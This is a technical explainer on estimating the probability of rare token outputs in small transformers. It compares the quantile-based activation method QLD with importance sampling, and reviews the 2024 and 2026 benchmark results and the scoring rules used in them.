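In the two-dimensional model from the first section, the target has unembedding vector $(1, 0)$ and its rivals have $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The target's acceptance region is the wedge where $v_1 > v_2$ and $2v_1 + v_2 > 0$. Suppose five ordinary inputs give the activations $(-10, -1)$, $(-6, 3)$, $(-2, 7)$, $(2, 11)$ and $(6, -15)$. None is in the wedge. The last comes closest, with a logit of 6 for the target and 9 for the second rival.

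The mean, the covariance and the Cholesky matrix are

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 32 & -16 \\ -16 & 80 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \sqrt2 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In whitened coordinates, the wedge is the set of points whose first coordinate exceeds 0.35 plus the absolute value of the second. Its closest point to the mean is $(0.35, 0)$, so $d = (1, 0)$. Each sample's $a$ is its first whitened coordinate. Only the second entry of $b$ can be nonzero, and it equals the sample's second whitened coordinate.

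| Final activation | $a$ | $b$ (second coordinate) | Values of $a$ accepted with this $b$ | Sampled $a$ values among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-10, -1)$ | −1.41 | −0.71 | above 1.06 | 1 |
| $(-6, 3)$ | −0.71 | 0 | above 0.35 | 2 |
| $(-2, 7)$ | 0 | 0.71 | above 1.06 | 1 |
| $(2, 11)$ | 0.71 | 1.41 | above 1.77 | 0 |
| $(6, -15)$ | 1.41 | −1.41 | above 1.77 | 0 |

Four of the 25 pairs are accepted, so $\hat p = 0.16$. One accepted pair combines the fifth sample's $a$, 1.41, with the second sample's $b$, 0. The recombined activation is $(6, -3)$, which gives the target a logit of 6 and both rivals −3. The fifth sample had a high enough $a$ but too extreme a $b$, and the second had the ideal $b$ but too low an $a$.

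Plain counting gives an estimate of zero for the same five samples. GLD gives about 0.04, since the five margins are −21, −9, −9, −9 and −3, with mean −10.2 and standard deviation 5.9. We can't tell from five samples which estimate is best, but we can see that QLD uses information that the margin omits. The second, third and fourth inputs all have a margin of −9, yet their remainders require quite different values of $a$ to produce the target.

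### What QLD assumes

QLD does not assume that either part is Gaussian. If the sampled values of $a$ form several clumps, or a few of them are extreme, the recombined samples have the same clumps and extremes. Suppose the target requires $a$ to be above 15 and $b$ to have some property, and each happens independently on one input in 10,000, so $p = 10^{-8}$. A batch of 65,536 inputs will contain about seven inputs that meet each condition and almost certainly none that meet both, but QLD will count about $7 \times 7$ accepted pairs out of 4.3 billion, which is close to the right answer. A Gaussian with the same variance as $a$ would exceed 15 with a probability of only about $4 \times 10^{-51}$.

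QLD is also less sensitive than GLD to a covariance matrix that misrepresents the spread of the activations, because it uses the matrix only to choose how to split them. An inaccurate matrix can leave the two parts slightly correlated or make the direction of the split less suitable, but it does not stretch the distribution of either part.

However, QLD cannot extrapolate along $d$. Every $a$ and $b$ comes from a real input, so QLD can only produce new combinations of observed parts, and no recombined sample has an $a$ higher than the highest one observed. If the wedge in the example started at 1.5 along $d$ instead of 0.35, no pair would qualify, because the highest sampled $a$ is 1.41. QLD's estimate would then be exactly zero, whereas a two-dimensional Gaussian fitted to the same samples would give about 0.02.

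Wu and Hilton tried to fill this gap by modeling one of the two parts as Gaussian after all, with the mean and covariance measured from the samples. If that part is $a$, which has mean zero and variance one after whitening, the estimate becomes

$$\hat p = \frac1n \sum_{j} \big[\Phi(r_j) - \Phi(\ell_j)\big],$$

where the sum leaves out any $b_j$ whose interval is empty. QLD uses the same expression with the observed share of samples below each limit in place of $\Phi$. The Gaussian version can return a positive estimate even when every recombined sample is far from the acceptance region. It nevertheless did worse than standard QLD in their experiments, which fits Hilton's account of why they abandoned the original Gaussian model.

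The Gaussian version is easier to train against because its formula, which uses $\Phi$, changes smoothly as the limits move. QLD's estimate is a count divided by $n^2$. A tiny change to the model's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot lower the estimate directly. Training against QLD would first require replacing the count with a smooth approximation.

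QLD requires $a$ and $b$ to be independent. Parulekar and Liu stress that uncorrelated parts need not be. This assumption affects the estimate even when the target occurs in the sample. Suppose one of the 65,536 inputs produces the target, but its $a$ gives the target only when paired with its own $b$, and vice versa. Plain counting would estimate $p$ at $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. QLD would find one accepted pair among 4.3 billion and return $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$, because if the parts were independent, that $a$ and that $b$ would rarely occur together again.

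QLD may also recombine parts into activations that no input could produce. Parulekar and Liu note that a point in activation space need not correspond to any sequence of tokens, which affects both QLD and their own estimator. For instance, if one part reflects the last word of the input and the other reflects whether the text is code, QLD could pair a word that occurs only in prose with a remainder that occurs only in code. That pair would still raise the estimate if it lay in the acceptance region.

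The basic idea allows more than two parts, and every part can have several dimensions. Wu notes that splitting the whitened space into $k$ uncorrelated parts would yield $n^k$ recombined samples, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for three parts and 65,536 inputs. But sorting works only in one dimension. With two multidimensional parts, the method would generally have to check all $n^2$ pairs. With three parts, even if one is one-dimensional, it would have to find a separate interval for each of the $n^2$ combinations of the other two. Each additional part also adds an independence assumption. Wu and Hilton separated one dimension from the rest because this keeps the count fast, and Wu leaves the accuracy of other splits to future work.

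### One set of samples for every target

The first three steps of QLD do not depend on the target token, so the activations, mean, covariance and whitening matrix computed from 65,536 inputs can be reused for every token in the vocabulary. Only the direction $d$, the split and the count must be recomputed for each one. GLD shares this property, but importance sampling does not, because inputs chosen to make *tree* likely are of little use for estimating how often the model outputs an unrelated word.

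The benchmark tested 256 targets for each combination of model and input distribution. At about 65,536 model runs per estimate, importance sampling needs about 16.8 million runs for each set of 256 targets, while QLD needs 65,536 in total. In Parulekar and Liu's timings for the two-layer model, the two importance sampling methods took 72 and 132 seconds per target, while QLD took 1.33. The QLD figure excludes the time to collect the shared activations, so its advantage is smaller when estimating only one token's probability. Wu notes that running the model on the samples takes more computation than any other part of a single QLD estimate.

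Because the target tokens share samples, an unusual input in the batch can affect the estimates for many tokens at once. Averaging over targets then does not cancel the resulting errors as it would if each target had its own sample.

QLD also works with more input distributions than importance sampling does. Importance sampling requires calculating each input's probability under $D$, and one of the two importance sampling methods in the benchmark is defined only for inputs whose tokens are drawn independently. The Alignment Research Center notes that QLD and GLD would work unchanged with other input distributions. For example, they could run on a collection of real conversations, even though nobody can calculate the probability of a given conversation.

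## How many samples recombination saves, and the choice of direction

QLD's 4.3 billion recombined samples are worth far fewer than 4.3 billion real ones, because they all reuse the same 65,536 values of $a$ and $b$. The benefit depends on whether the target requires unusual values of both $a$ and $b$ or of only one. If only $a$ matters, pairing it with different values of $b$ changes nothing, and QLD does no better than counting.

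### The number of samples needed

Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a simplified case in which $a$ and $b$ are single numbers, independent and standard Gaussian. The model outputs the target when

$$\alpha a + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, b > T,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much $a$ contributes. The squares of the two coefficients add up to one, so the left-hand side is itself a standard Gaussian. The true probability is therefore $p = \Phi(-T)$ for every $\alpha$, which falls roughly as $e^{-T^2/2}$ when $T$ is large.

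The largest of $n$ standard Gaussian draws is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Counting relies on sums that occur on real inputs, so it needs $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ to reach $T$, which takes $n \approx e^{T^2/2} \approx 1/p$ samples. QLD can pair the largest $a$ with the largest $b$ even if they come from different inputs. It therefore needs only

$$\big(\alpha + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\big)\sqrt{2 \ln n} \geq T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \approx p^{-1/(\alpha + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2})^2}.$$

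This is roughly the number of samples at which QLD starts to return positive estimates consistently, but accurate estimates need more. The derivation ignores factors that change slowly with $T$, so the results give only the order of magnitude.

Wu and Hilton consider three ways of splitting the contribution:

| Split | The model outputs the target when | Samples needed | At $p = 10^{-5}$ | At $p = 10^{-9}$ | Lowest $p$ within reach of 65,536 samples |
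|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a > T$ | $p^{-1}$ | 100,000 | 1,000,000,000 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Uneven | $a + 2b > \sqrt5\,T$ | $p^{-5/9}$ | 600 | 100,000 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Even | $a + b > \sqrt2\,T$ | $p^{-1/2}$ | 320 | 32,000 | $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The split does not have to be exactly even. At $p = 10^{-9}$, when $b$ contributes twice as much as $a$, QLD needs about three times as many samples as with an even split, but still 10,000 times fewer than counting.

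Wu and Hilton chose their budget with this calculation in mind. The square of 65,536 exceeds $10^9$, so an ideal QLD could cover the benchmark's whole range, though only barely at the bottom. With an even split and $p = 10^{-9}$, a batch of 65,536 contains an accepted pair only a little more than half the time.

### One dimension against 511

In the models tested, the final activation has 512 dimensions. Because $a$ covers one of them and $b$ covers the other 511, an arbitrary direction $d$ would give $b$ nearly all the influence.

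If the whitened activation $u$ is Gaussian and the model outputs the target when $w \cdot u > T$ for some unit vector $w$, then splitting along $d$ gives the simplified case above, with $\alpha = |d \cdot w|$. For a random $d$, $\alpha$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$, and the formula gives $p^{-0.92}$ samples. At $p = 10^{-9}$, that is 190 million, only about five times fewer than counting needs.

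An even split requires $\alpha^2 = 1/2$, and the average direction has $\alpha^2 = 1/512$, so the chosen direction must have 256 times the average share of the influence. Wu's informal rule is that $d$ should be more important than an average direction by a factor of half the number of dimensions, which is also 256.

### The shortest accepting vector

Wu and Hilton's solution is to point $d$ along the shortest accepting vector. If $S$ is the acceptance region in whitened coordinates, this vector is

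$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in S} \lVert u \rVert, \qquad d = \frac{u^*}{\lVert u^* \rVert}.$$

The mean activation is at the origin in these coordinates, so $u^*$ is the smallest change from the mean that makes the model output the target. Distance is measured relative to how much the activations normally vary in each direction.

The Alignment Research Center also describes the shortest vector in $S$ as the most likely activation given that the model has output the target, if activations are Gaussian. The density of a standard Gaussian is proportional to $e^{-\lVert u \rVert^2/2}$, which decreases with length, so this vector has the highest density in $S$.

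The shortest accepting vector is the most likely accepting activation, but it is not a typical activation. Whitened activations have a variance of one in each of about 512 directions, so their root-mean-square length is about 22.6, whatever their distribution. The shortest accepting vector could have a length of only 4 or 5, because it departs from the mean in a single direction. QLD uses this vector only to choose the direction of the split, so it doesn't matter whether any real input produces an activation near it.

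Wu and Hilton settled on this direction after trying several. One rejected candidate was the target's own unembedding vector, translated into whitened coordinates. Moving that way raises the target's logit, but it also raises the logit of any rival with a similar unembedding vector, so the target might never overtake that rival. The other was the average of a standard Gaussian restricted to the acceptance region. This average reflects where most of the region's probability lies instead of only its nearest point, but it is hard to calculate when the region has so little probability.

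### Finding the vector by repeated projection

In whitened coordinates, the target beats rival $i$ when

$$g_i \cdot u + c_i > 0, \qquad g_i = A^\top (w_t - w_i), \quad c_i = (w_t - w_i) \cdot \mu.$$

Finding the nearest point of one such half-space takes one line of algebra, but there is no such formula for the intersection of all 48,261. Wu and Hilton use an iterative procedure:

1. Start at $x = 0$, the mean activation.
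2. Pick at random one of the rivals that still beat the target at $x$, and move $x$ to the nearest point of that rival's half-space:
$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{g_i \cdot x + c_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert^2}\, g_i.$$
3. If the target now beats every rival, up to a small tolerance, multiply $x$ by 0.99 to move it slightly back towards the mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. After 200 projections, return the next $x$ that passes the test in step 3, without shrinking it.

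Each projection brings $x$ closer to every point of the acceptance region, since the whole region lies inside the half-space. It may put $x$ back on the wrong side of another rival's boundary, which a later projection must correct. Projections alone find a point in the region, but not necessarily the shortest one. The shrinking in step 3 repeatedly pulls $x$ out of the region towards the mean, and the next projections push it back in at a point that tends to be closer to the mean.

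In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the wedge has the boundaries $u_1 - u_2 = 0.35$ and $u_1 + u_2 = 0.35$. Starting from the origin, projecting onto the first boundary moves $x$ to $(0.18, -0.18)$, and projecting onto the second moves it to $(0.35, 0)$, the point of the wedge nearest the origin. Two steps are enough because the boundaries are perpendicular, so the second projection does not undo the first. At other angles, $x$ can land too far along one of the boundaries, and the shrinking gradually brings it back.

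According to Wu, the search uses a trivial fraction of QLD's total computation. The tolerance test is easier to get wrong, and Parulekar and Liu later corrected an error in its public code.

### An upper bound for Gaussian activations

The length of the shortest accepting vector, $\beta = \lVert u^* \rVert$, also limits how large $p$ can be. Every point $u$ in the acceptance region satisfies $d \cdot u \geq \beta$. If some accepted $u$ did not, points close to $u^*$ on the line segment from $u^*$ to $u$ would be shorter than $u^*$. The region is convex, so those points would also be accepted, which is impossible because $u^*$ is the shortest accepting vector.

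The model can therefore output the target only when $a \geq \beta$. If whitened activations were Gaussian, $a$ would be a standard Gaussian, and so

$$p \leq \Phi(-\beta).$$

In the two-dimensional example, $\beta \approx 0.35$ and the bound is 0.36. The exact probability under a Gaussian is lower, at 0.16, because the wedge covers only part of the half-plane beyond $u^*$.

The bound depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Under that assumption, it is $10^{-9}$ for $\beta = 6$. If we know only that $a$ has mean zero and variance one, the best guarantee is $p \leq 1/(1+\beta^2)$, or 2.7%.

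Structural engineers use the same construction to estimate how often a structure will fail. They transform the random loads and material strengths into uncorrelated standard Gaussian variables. They call the failure point nearest to the origin the design point, and its distance from the origin the reliability index, $\beta$. The first-order reliability method then estimates the failure probability as $\Phi(-\beta)$, which treats the curved failure boundary as flat.

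Hasofer and Lind introduced the index in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974) because they wanted a measure of reliability that would not change when engineers rewrote the failure criterion in an equivalent form. An earlier method based on means and variances lacked this property, as Der Kiureghian explains in *Structural and System Reliability*. GLD has a similar weakness. Replacing every margin with its cube root would change $\mu/\sigma$, and therefore GLD's estimate, even though the target would still have the highest logit on the same inputs. The index $\beta$ would stay the same, because it depends only on the acceptance region and the mean and covariance of the activations.

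### When the direction gives an even split

The same geometry shows when the shortest accepting vector is a good choice for QLD. Since the target requires $a \geq \beta$,

$$p = \Pr[a \geq \beta] \cdot \Pr[\text{target} \mid a \geq \beta].$$

QLD cannot return a positive estimate until the sample contains an $a$ of at least $\beta$. The first factor thus sets a minimum sample size, and QLD can save samples only if the second factor is small.

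Suppose the target has only one serious rival. The acceptance region is then nearly a half-space, and $d$ is perpendicular to its boundary. This is the case with no split, because $a$ alone determines whether the model outputs the target. For Gaussian activations and $p = 10^{-9}$, $\beta$ is 6, and QLD would need about a billion samples. With a direction at 45 degrees to $d$, the split would be even and QLD would need only about 32,000, so the direction that most affects the output can be a poor choice.

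Now suppose the target requires $a > 4$ and 15 independent components of $b$ to be positive. Each of the 15 conditions holds half the time, so all of them hold together only once in 32,768 inputs. An $a$ above 4 is about equally rare, so $p$ is again about $10^{-9}$. A batch of 65,536 inputs contains on average two suitable values of $a$ and two suitable remainders, which make about four accepted pairs. The shortest accepting vector still points along $a$, and here that direction splits the contribution almost evenly between $a$ and the remainder.

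A real target token competes with tens of thousands of others, so its logit will often still have to exceed many other logits after $a$ moves past $\beta$, as in the second example. But the definition of the vector does not guarantee an even split. The bound $\Phi(-\beta)$ is exact in the first example but about 33,000 times too high in the second, so it is a poor substitute for QLD where QLD works best.

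### Variance and bias

Dependence between $a$ and $b$ can bias QLD's estimate, while an uneven split makes individual estimates vary more. If the two parts are independent, the estimate is correct on average for any choice of direction, apart from small errors in the measured mean and covariance. At $p = 10^{-9}$, a batch of 65,536 then yields 4.3 accepted pairs on average. With no split, QLD fails as counting does, because almost every batch gives an estimate of zero and the rare exception gives one that is far too high.

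The variance is easy to calculate when the target requires one condition on $a$, with probability $p_a$, and a separate one on $b$, with probability $p_b$. QLD's estimate is then the product of the two observed frequencies. Once the sample contains many inputs that meet each condition, the estimate's relative variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n p_a} + \frac{1}{n p_b}.$$

For a fixed product $p = p_a p_b$, this is smallest with an even split, $p_a = p_b = \sqrt p$. At $p = 10^{-9}$, an even split needs about 6.3 million samples for a typical error of ten percent, while counting needs $10^{11}$. A less even split needs more samples, but for any split the variance shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

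Dependence causes bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. Suppose that in the example with 15 conditions, remainders that meet all of them are 100 times more common among inputs with $a > 4$ than among inputs in general. The true probability is then about $10^{-7}$, but QLD would still converge to $10^{-9}$ because it pairs each high $a$ with remainders from all inputs. If remainders that meet all the conditions were instead 100 times less common among inputs with $a > 4$, the true probability would be $10^{-11}$, and QLD would again converge to $10^{-9}$.

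Repeating QLD with fresh inputs reveals its variance but not its bias, since a biased estimator can return nearly the same wrong answer every time. Detecting bias requires either the true probability or a direct test of whether $a$ and $b$ are independent. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD on much larger samples, its accuracy improved and then leveled off, which suggests that bias is the main remaining problem.

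Using the shortest accepting vector as $d$ does little to reduce any dependence between $a$ and $b$ that remains after whitening. This vector depends only on the mean and covariance of the activations and on the unembedding matrix, and whitening has already removed every dependence that the covariance can reveal.

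## How the fitted estimators scored against importance sampling

In 2024, Wu and Hilton found that two importance sampling methods were more accurate on average than either fitted estimator, GLD or QLD. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu reran QLD and the two sampling methods on the same benchmark, and QLD scored much better than both. Apart from a bug fix in QLD, the methods were the same. The two papers differ mainly in how they score an estimate of zero and in whether they penalize an estimator that is always wrong by the same factor.

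### Models, inputs and targets

The benchmark uses three small transformers with one, two and four layers. All three have 512-dimensional final activations and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and were trained on a mix of web text and Python code.

Wu and Hilton ran each model on eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal digits, random English words, Spanish tokens, Python tokens followed by a colon, and "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by fragments in capital letters. In all eight, the tokens at different positions are independent. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only after the methods were final, to avoid tuning them to the test.

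Pairing each of three models with each of eight distributions gives 24 settings. For each setting, Wu and Hilton ran the model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often it output each token. They picked up to 256 target tokens at random from those with $p$ between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Some settings had fewer than 256 such tokens. Parulekar and Liu, who used the same counts, had 2,048 targets across the eight distributions for the one-layer model, but 1,951 and 1,927 for the two deeper ones.

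The "true" probabilities are also estimates, based on 4.3 billion runs. A token with $p = 10^{-9}$ appears about 4.3 times in that many runs, so the standard error of its measured probability is about 48%. The standard error falls to 15% at $10^{-8}$ and 5% at $10^{-7}$. These errors are small compared with those of the estimators. In Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs, one standard deviation of QLD's error across tokens was a factor of 4 in the best setting and about 60 in the worst.

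Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 model runs per target. QLD and GLD can reuse one batch of runs for every target in a setting, but the benchmark does not account for this saving. It therefore compares accuracy at equal computation only for someone estimating the probability of a single token.

### How the sampling methods search

Importance sampling needs a distribution $Q$ under which the model outputs the target often. Wu and Hilton tried two, which both tilt the original distribution $D$ towards inputs that give the target a high logit.

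Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the distribution at each position separately. If $D_i(x_i)$ is the original probability of token $x_i$ at position $i$, the new probability is

$$Q_i(x_i) \propto D_i(x_i)\, \exp\!\big(s_i(x_i)/T\big).$$

The score $s_i(x_i)$ measures how much putting $x_i$ at position $i$ tends to raise the target's logit. ITGIS computes it from the gradient of the logit, averaged over inputs from $Q$. A gradient gives only a linear approximation, and separate scores for each position cannot represent combinations of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, no token raises the logit on its own, so ITGIS does not favor any token.

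Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole:

$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\, \exp\!\big(z_t(x)/T\big).$$

This handles combinations, but nobody can sample from such a $Q$ directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, using gradients to favor promising replacements, and accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under $Q$. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

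In both formulas, $T$ sets how strongly $Q$ favors high logits. If $T$ is too high, $Q$ hardly differs from $D$ and the target stays rare. If $T$ is too low, $Q$ concentrates on a few inputs. Hilton points out that importance sampling has to cover every kind of input that triggers the target, whereas an attacker needs only one input that works. If the triggering inputs fall into 100 equally common kinds and $Q$ almost never produces 99 of them, the estimate will usually be about 100 times too low, even if the search finds many triggering inputs.

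### The Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$L(p, \hat p) = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which is zero when the estimate is exactly right and depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $\hat p$. Ordinary squared error would not work here, because errors on targets near $10^{-5}$ would swamp everything that happens near $10^{-9}$.

Suppose $p = 10^{-7}$. An estimate of $10^{-8}$ is ten times too low and has a loss of $10 - 2.3 - 1 = 6.7$. An estimate of $10^{-6}$ is ten times too high and has a loss of $0.1 + 2.3 - 1 = 1.4$. The loss is 94.4 for an estimate 100 times too low and 3.6 for one 100 times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

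The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that someone who is unsure about $p$ gets the best expected score by reporting the probability-weighted average of its possible values. If $p$ is equally likely to be $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-5}$, the best report is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Under squared error on the logarithm of $p$, the best report would be $10^{-7}$, the midpoint on a log scale, which is 50 times lower. The average is more useful for rare failures because it determines how many failures to expect.

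### The calibration fit

Because the sampling methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton could not score the estimates as they were. They first replaced each estimate $\hat p$ with

$$a\,\hat p^{\,c} + b,$$

and chose the three constants to minimize the average loss, separately for each method and setting. As with GLD's constants, they scored each token with values fitted to the other tokens.

The constant $b$ turns every zero into a positive number. That number can be a fairly good estimate, because importance sampling returns zero more often on rarer targets, so a zero is evidence that the target is rare. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best single estimate for a group of tokens is their average probability. If the targets on which a method returned zero have an average $p$ of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the fit can set $b$ near that value, which changes the estimate for those targets from zero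 to about one in five million.

The constant $a$ removes any error that is the same for all tokens. An estimator that is always 1,000 times too high gets a perfect score with $a = 0.001$. The exponent $c$ does the same for errors that grow or shrink steadily with rarity. For example, suppose an estimator is right at $10^{-5}$ but 100 times too high at $10^{-9}$, and the error changes evenly in between on a log scale. Its estimates then span two powers of ten, while the true values span four. Setting $c = 2$ and adjusting $a$ removes the error completely.

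Most of the error left after the fit is scatter, or differences in error between tokens of similar rarity. The 2024 scores therefore measure how well an estimator's output predicts $p$ when $p$ is already known for a couple of hundred similar tokens.

### The 2024 scores

The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions, where lower is better. The first row is the loss from using the best constant estimate for every token. It also represents ordinary sampling, because sampling returns zero for nearly every target and the fit then maps almost all of those estimates to the same constant.

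| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

If equal numbers of targets fell into each power of ten between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, the best constant would be about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and would score 2.4. Knowing the range of $p$ and nothing about the particular token is therefore enough to score roughly 2.5. GLD improves on that by only 0.09 to 0.14.

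QLD does clearly better than the constant, but its advantage shrinks as the models get deeper. It achieves 71% of the best sampling method's improvement over the constant with one layer, 53% with two, and 40% with four. If the errors left after calibration are log-normal, a loss of $L$ corresponds to a typical error of a factor of $e^{\sqrt{2L}}$. For the four-layer model, this gives a factor of about 8 for QLD and 5.6 for MHIS. Both are poor by ordinary standards, and the difference between them is not enormous.

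Accuracy also varied a lot between input distributions. When a listener asked Hilton about this at a presentation of the results, he answered that some distributions might be much harder than others. Still, QLD beat both sampling methods in only one of the 24 settings, the one-layer model on Spanish tokens, so its lower average accuracy does not come from a few bad distributions. GLD, which fits a Gaussian to the margin, beat QLD, which recombines parts of real activations, in only four settings.

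ITGIS had the lowest loss for the one-layer model, and MHIS had the lowest for the other two. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions and more sensitive to combinations of input tokens, which MHIS, unlike ITGIS, can take into account.

Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error on the logarithm of the probability, and the order of the methods stayed the same. This measure treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate alike, so the ranking was not just a result of the Itakura–Saito loss's heavy penalty on underestimates.

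### What the 2024 result says about the approach

The Alignment Research Center calls QLD "an early proof of concept" for estimating rare probabilities from a model's activations and a presumption of independence, rather than by searching for inputs. QLD's scores support that limited claim, because it predicted $p$ better than a constant when its samples almost never contained the target, and it added to those samples only the assumption that two parts of the activation are independent.

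The benchmark also favored importance sampling. Its inputs had independent tokens, which ITGIS requires and which make MHIS much easier to implement. Wu and Hilton did not set out to include targets whose triggering inputs are especially hard to find, and activation extrapolation should have the advantage on those targets.

The same scores are still a negative result for the research agenda behind QLD. Its premise is that reasoning from a model's internals should eventually do at least as well as sampling, but in the agenda's first empirical test on language models, QLD scored worse than importance sampling. QLD also fell further behind as the models grew from one layer to four, and it is meant for much larger models. The baseline could also have been stronger. The Alignment Research Center says it did not try more advanced techniques, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, because it was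 more interested in activation extrapolation.

The 2024 evidence on accuracy better supports the negative reading. Importance sampling was the better choice for estimating the probability of one token in one of these models, and Hilton told an audience in 2025 that black-box methods were "kind of in the lead". But a first attempt with a simple method, on models of one to four layers, cannot show that improved fitted estimators would also be less accurate than importance sampling.

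### Scoring the raw estimates

Parulekar and Liu dropped the calibration fit, because it relies on true probabilities, and scored the estimates exactly as the methods produced them.

They first corrected the bug in the public QLD code's search for the shortest accepting vector. To allow for rounding errors, the search should ignore a rival whose lead over the target is smaller than some tolerance. The code had the sign of the tolerance wrong, so it also counted rivals slightly behind the target as winning. Each projection puts the point exactly on a rival's boundary, where the two logits are equal, so the code would still have counted that rival as winning and could have projected onto the same boundary again without moving. Fixing the bug improved QLD's results, so part of its deficit in 2024 came from the code rather than the method.

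The second obstacle was the infinite loss for zeros. Parulekar and Liu replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with a family of scoring rules called the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

$$L_{\text{SPB}}(p, \hat p) = p^{\alpha - 2} \int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt.$$

The integral adds up a penalty for every probability $t$ between the true value and the estimate. Dividing by $(t + \varepsilon)^\alpha$ makes the penalty larger when $t is$ close to zero, and a larger $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more relative to overestimates. The factor $p^{\alpha-2}$ makes an error of a given ratio count about equally for common and rare targets. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero.

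Without $\varepsilon$, setting $\alpha = 2$ gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and $\alpha = 0$ gives half the square of the relative error, $(\hat p - p)/p$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate that is $m$ times too high and one that is $m$ times too low have the same loss,

$$2\left(\sqrt m + \frac{1}{\sqrt m} - 2\right).$$

Parulekar and Liu suggest $\alpha = 1.5$ for neutral comparisons between methods and around 2 for overseeing the safety of a product. They suggest 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where a missed failure matters far more than a false alarm.

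The next table compares the two losses for a target with $p = 10^{-7}$, using $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, the value that Parulekar and Liu chose for $\alpha = 1.5$.

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | SPB loss, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | 16 |
| Zero | infinite | 334 |

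### The 2026 scores

With this scoring rule and no calibration, QLD beat both sampling methods on average for every model. Parulekar and Liu's estimator, GA-AMLS, had a lower loss than QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$, slightly lower for the two-layer model and clearly lower for the other two.

| Method | 1 layer, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 4 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 1 layer, $\alpha = 2$ | 2 layers, $\alpha = 2$ | 4 layers, $\alpha = 2$ |
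|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

QLD had a lower loss than both sampling methods in only one of 24 individual settings in 2024. In 2026 it did so in 22 of 24 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and in all 24 at $\alpha = 2$. The two exceptions at $\alpha = 1.5$ were the one- and two-layer models on the "icl" input distribution, where ITGIS had a lower loss.

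Under the new scoring rule, as in 2024, ITGIS did better than MHIS on the one-layer model, about equally well on the two-layer model and worse on the four-layer model. QLD's trend with depth reversed. Its calibrated loss had risen from 1.70 to 2.16 between one and four layers, while its raw loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ fell from 67 to 47. One possible explanation is that QLD's errors shrink overall in deeper models but become less uniform across tokens, so calibration removes less of them. The bug fix could also have affected the trend.

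### Zeros and the finite penalty

The sampling methods' huge losses come largely from estimates that collapsed to zero. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss for an estimate of zero is approximately

$$2\sqrt{p/\varepsilon} - 4.$$

The loss for an estimate of zero is about 30 for a target with $p = 10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 for one with $p = 10^{-5}$, so a few zeros can greatly raise a method's average loss. For example, a sampling method that is exactly right on nine targets out of ten and returns zero on the tenth, which has $p = 10^{-6}$, would have an average loss of about 107. That is worse than QLD's score, even though QLD's score is equivalent to being wrong by a factor of roughly 650 to 1,260 on every token.

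The size of this penalty depends on $\varepsilon$. With an $\varepsilon$ 100 times larger, the loss for a zero at $p = 10^{-6}$ would fall from about 1,065 to 103, and the same method would score about 10 and easily beat QLD. Parulekar and Liu chose $\varepsilon$ to change the loss for ordinary, nonzero errors by no more than about 5%. The penalty for zeros followed from that choice, not from a judgment about how harmful a zero is. When they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS stayed largely the same. The sampling methods' losses, however, fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ grew, enough at the largest values to change their position relative to the other two.

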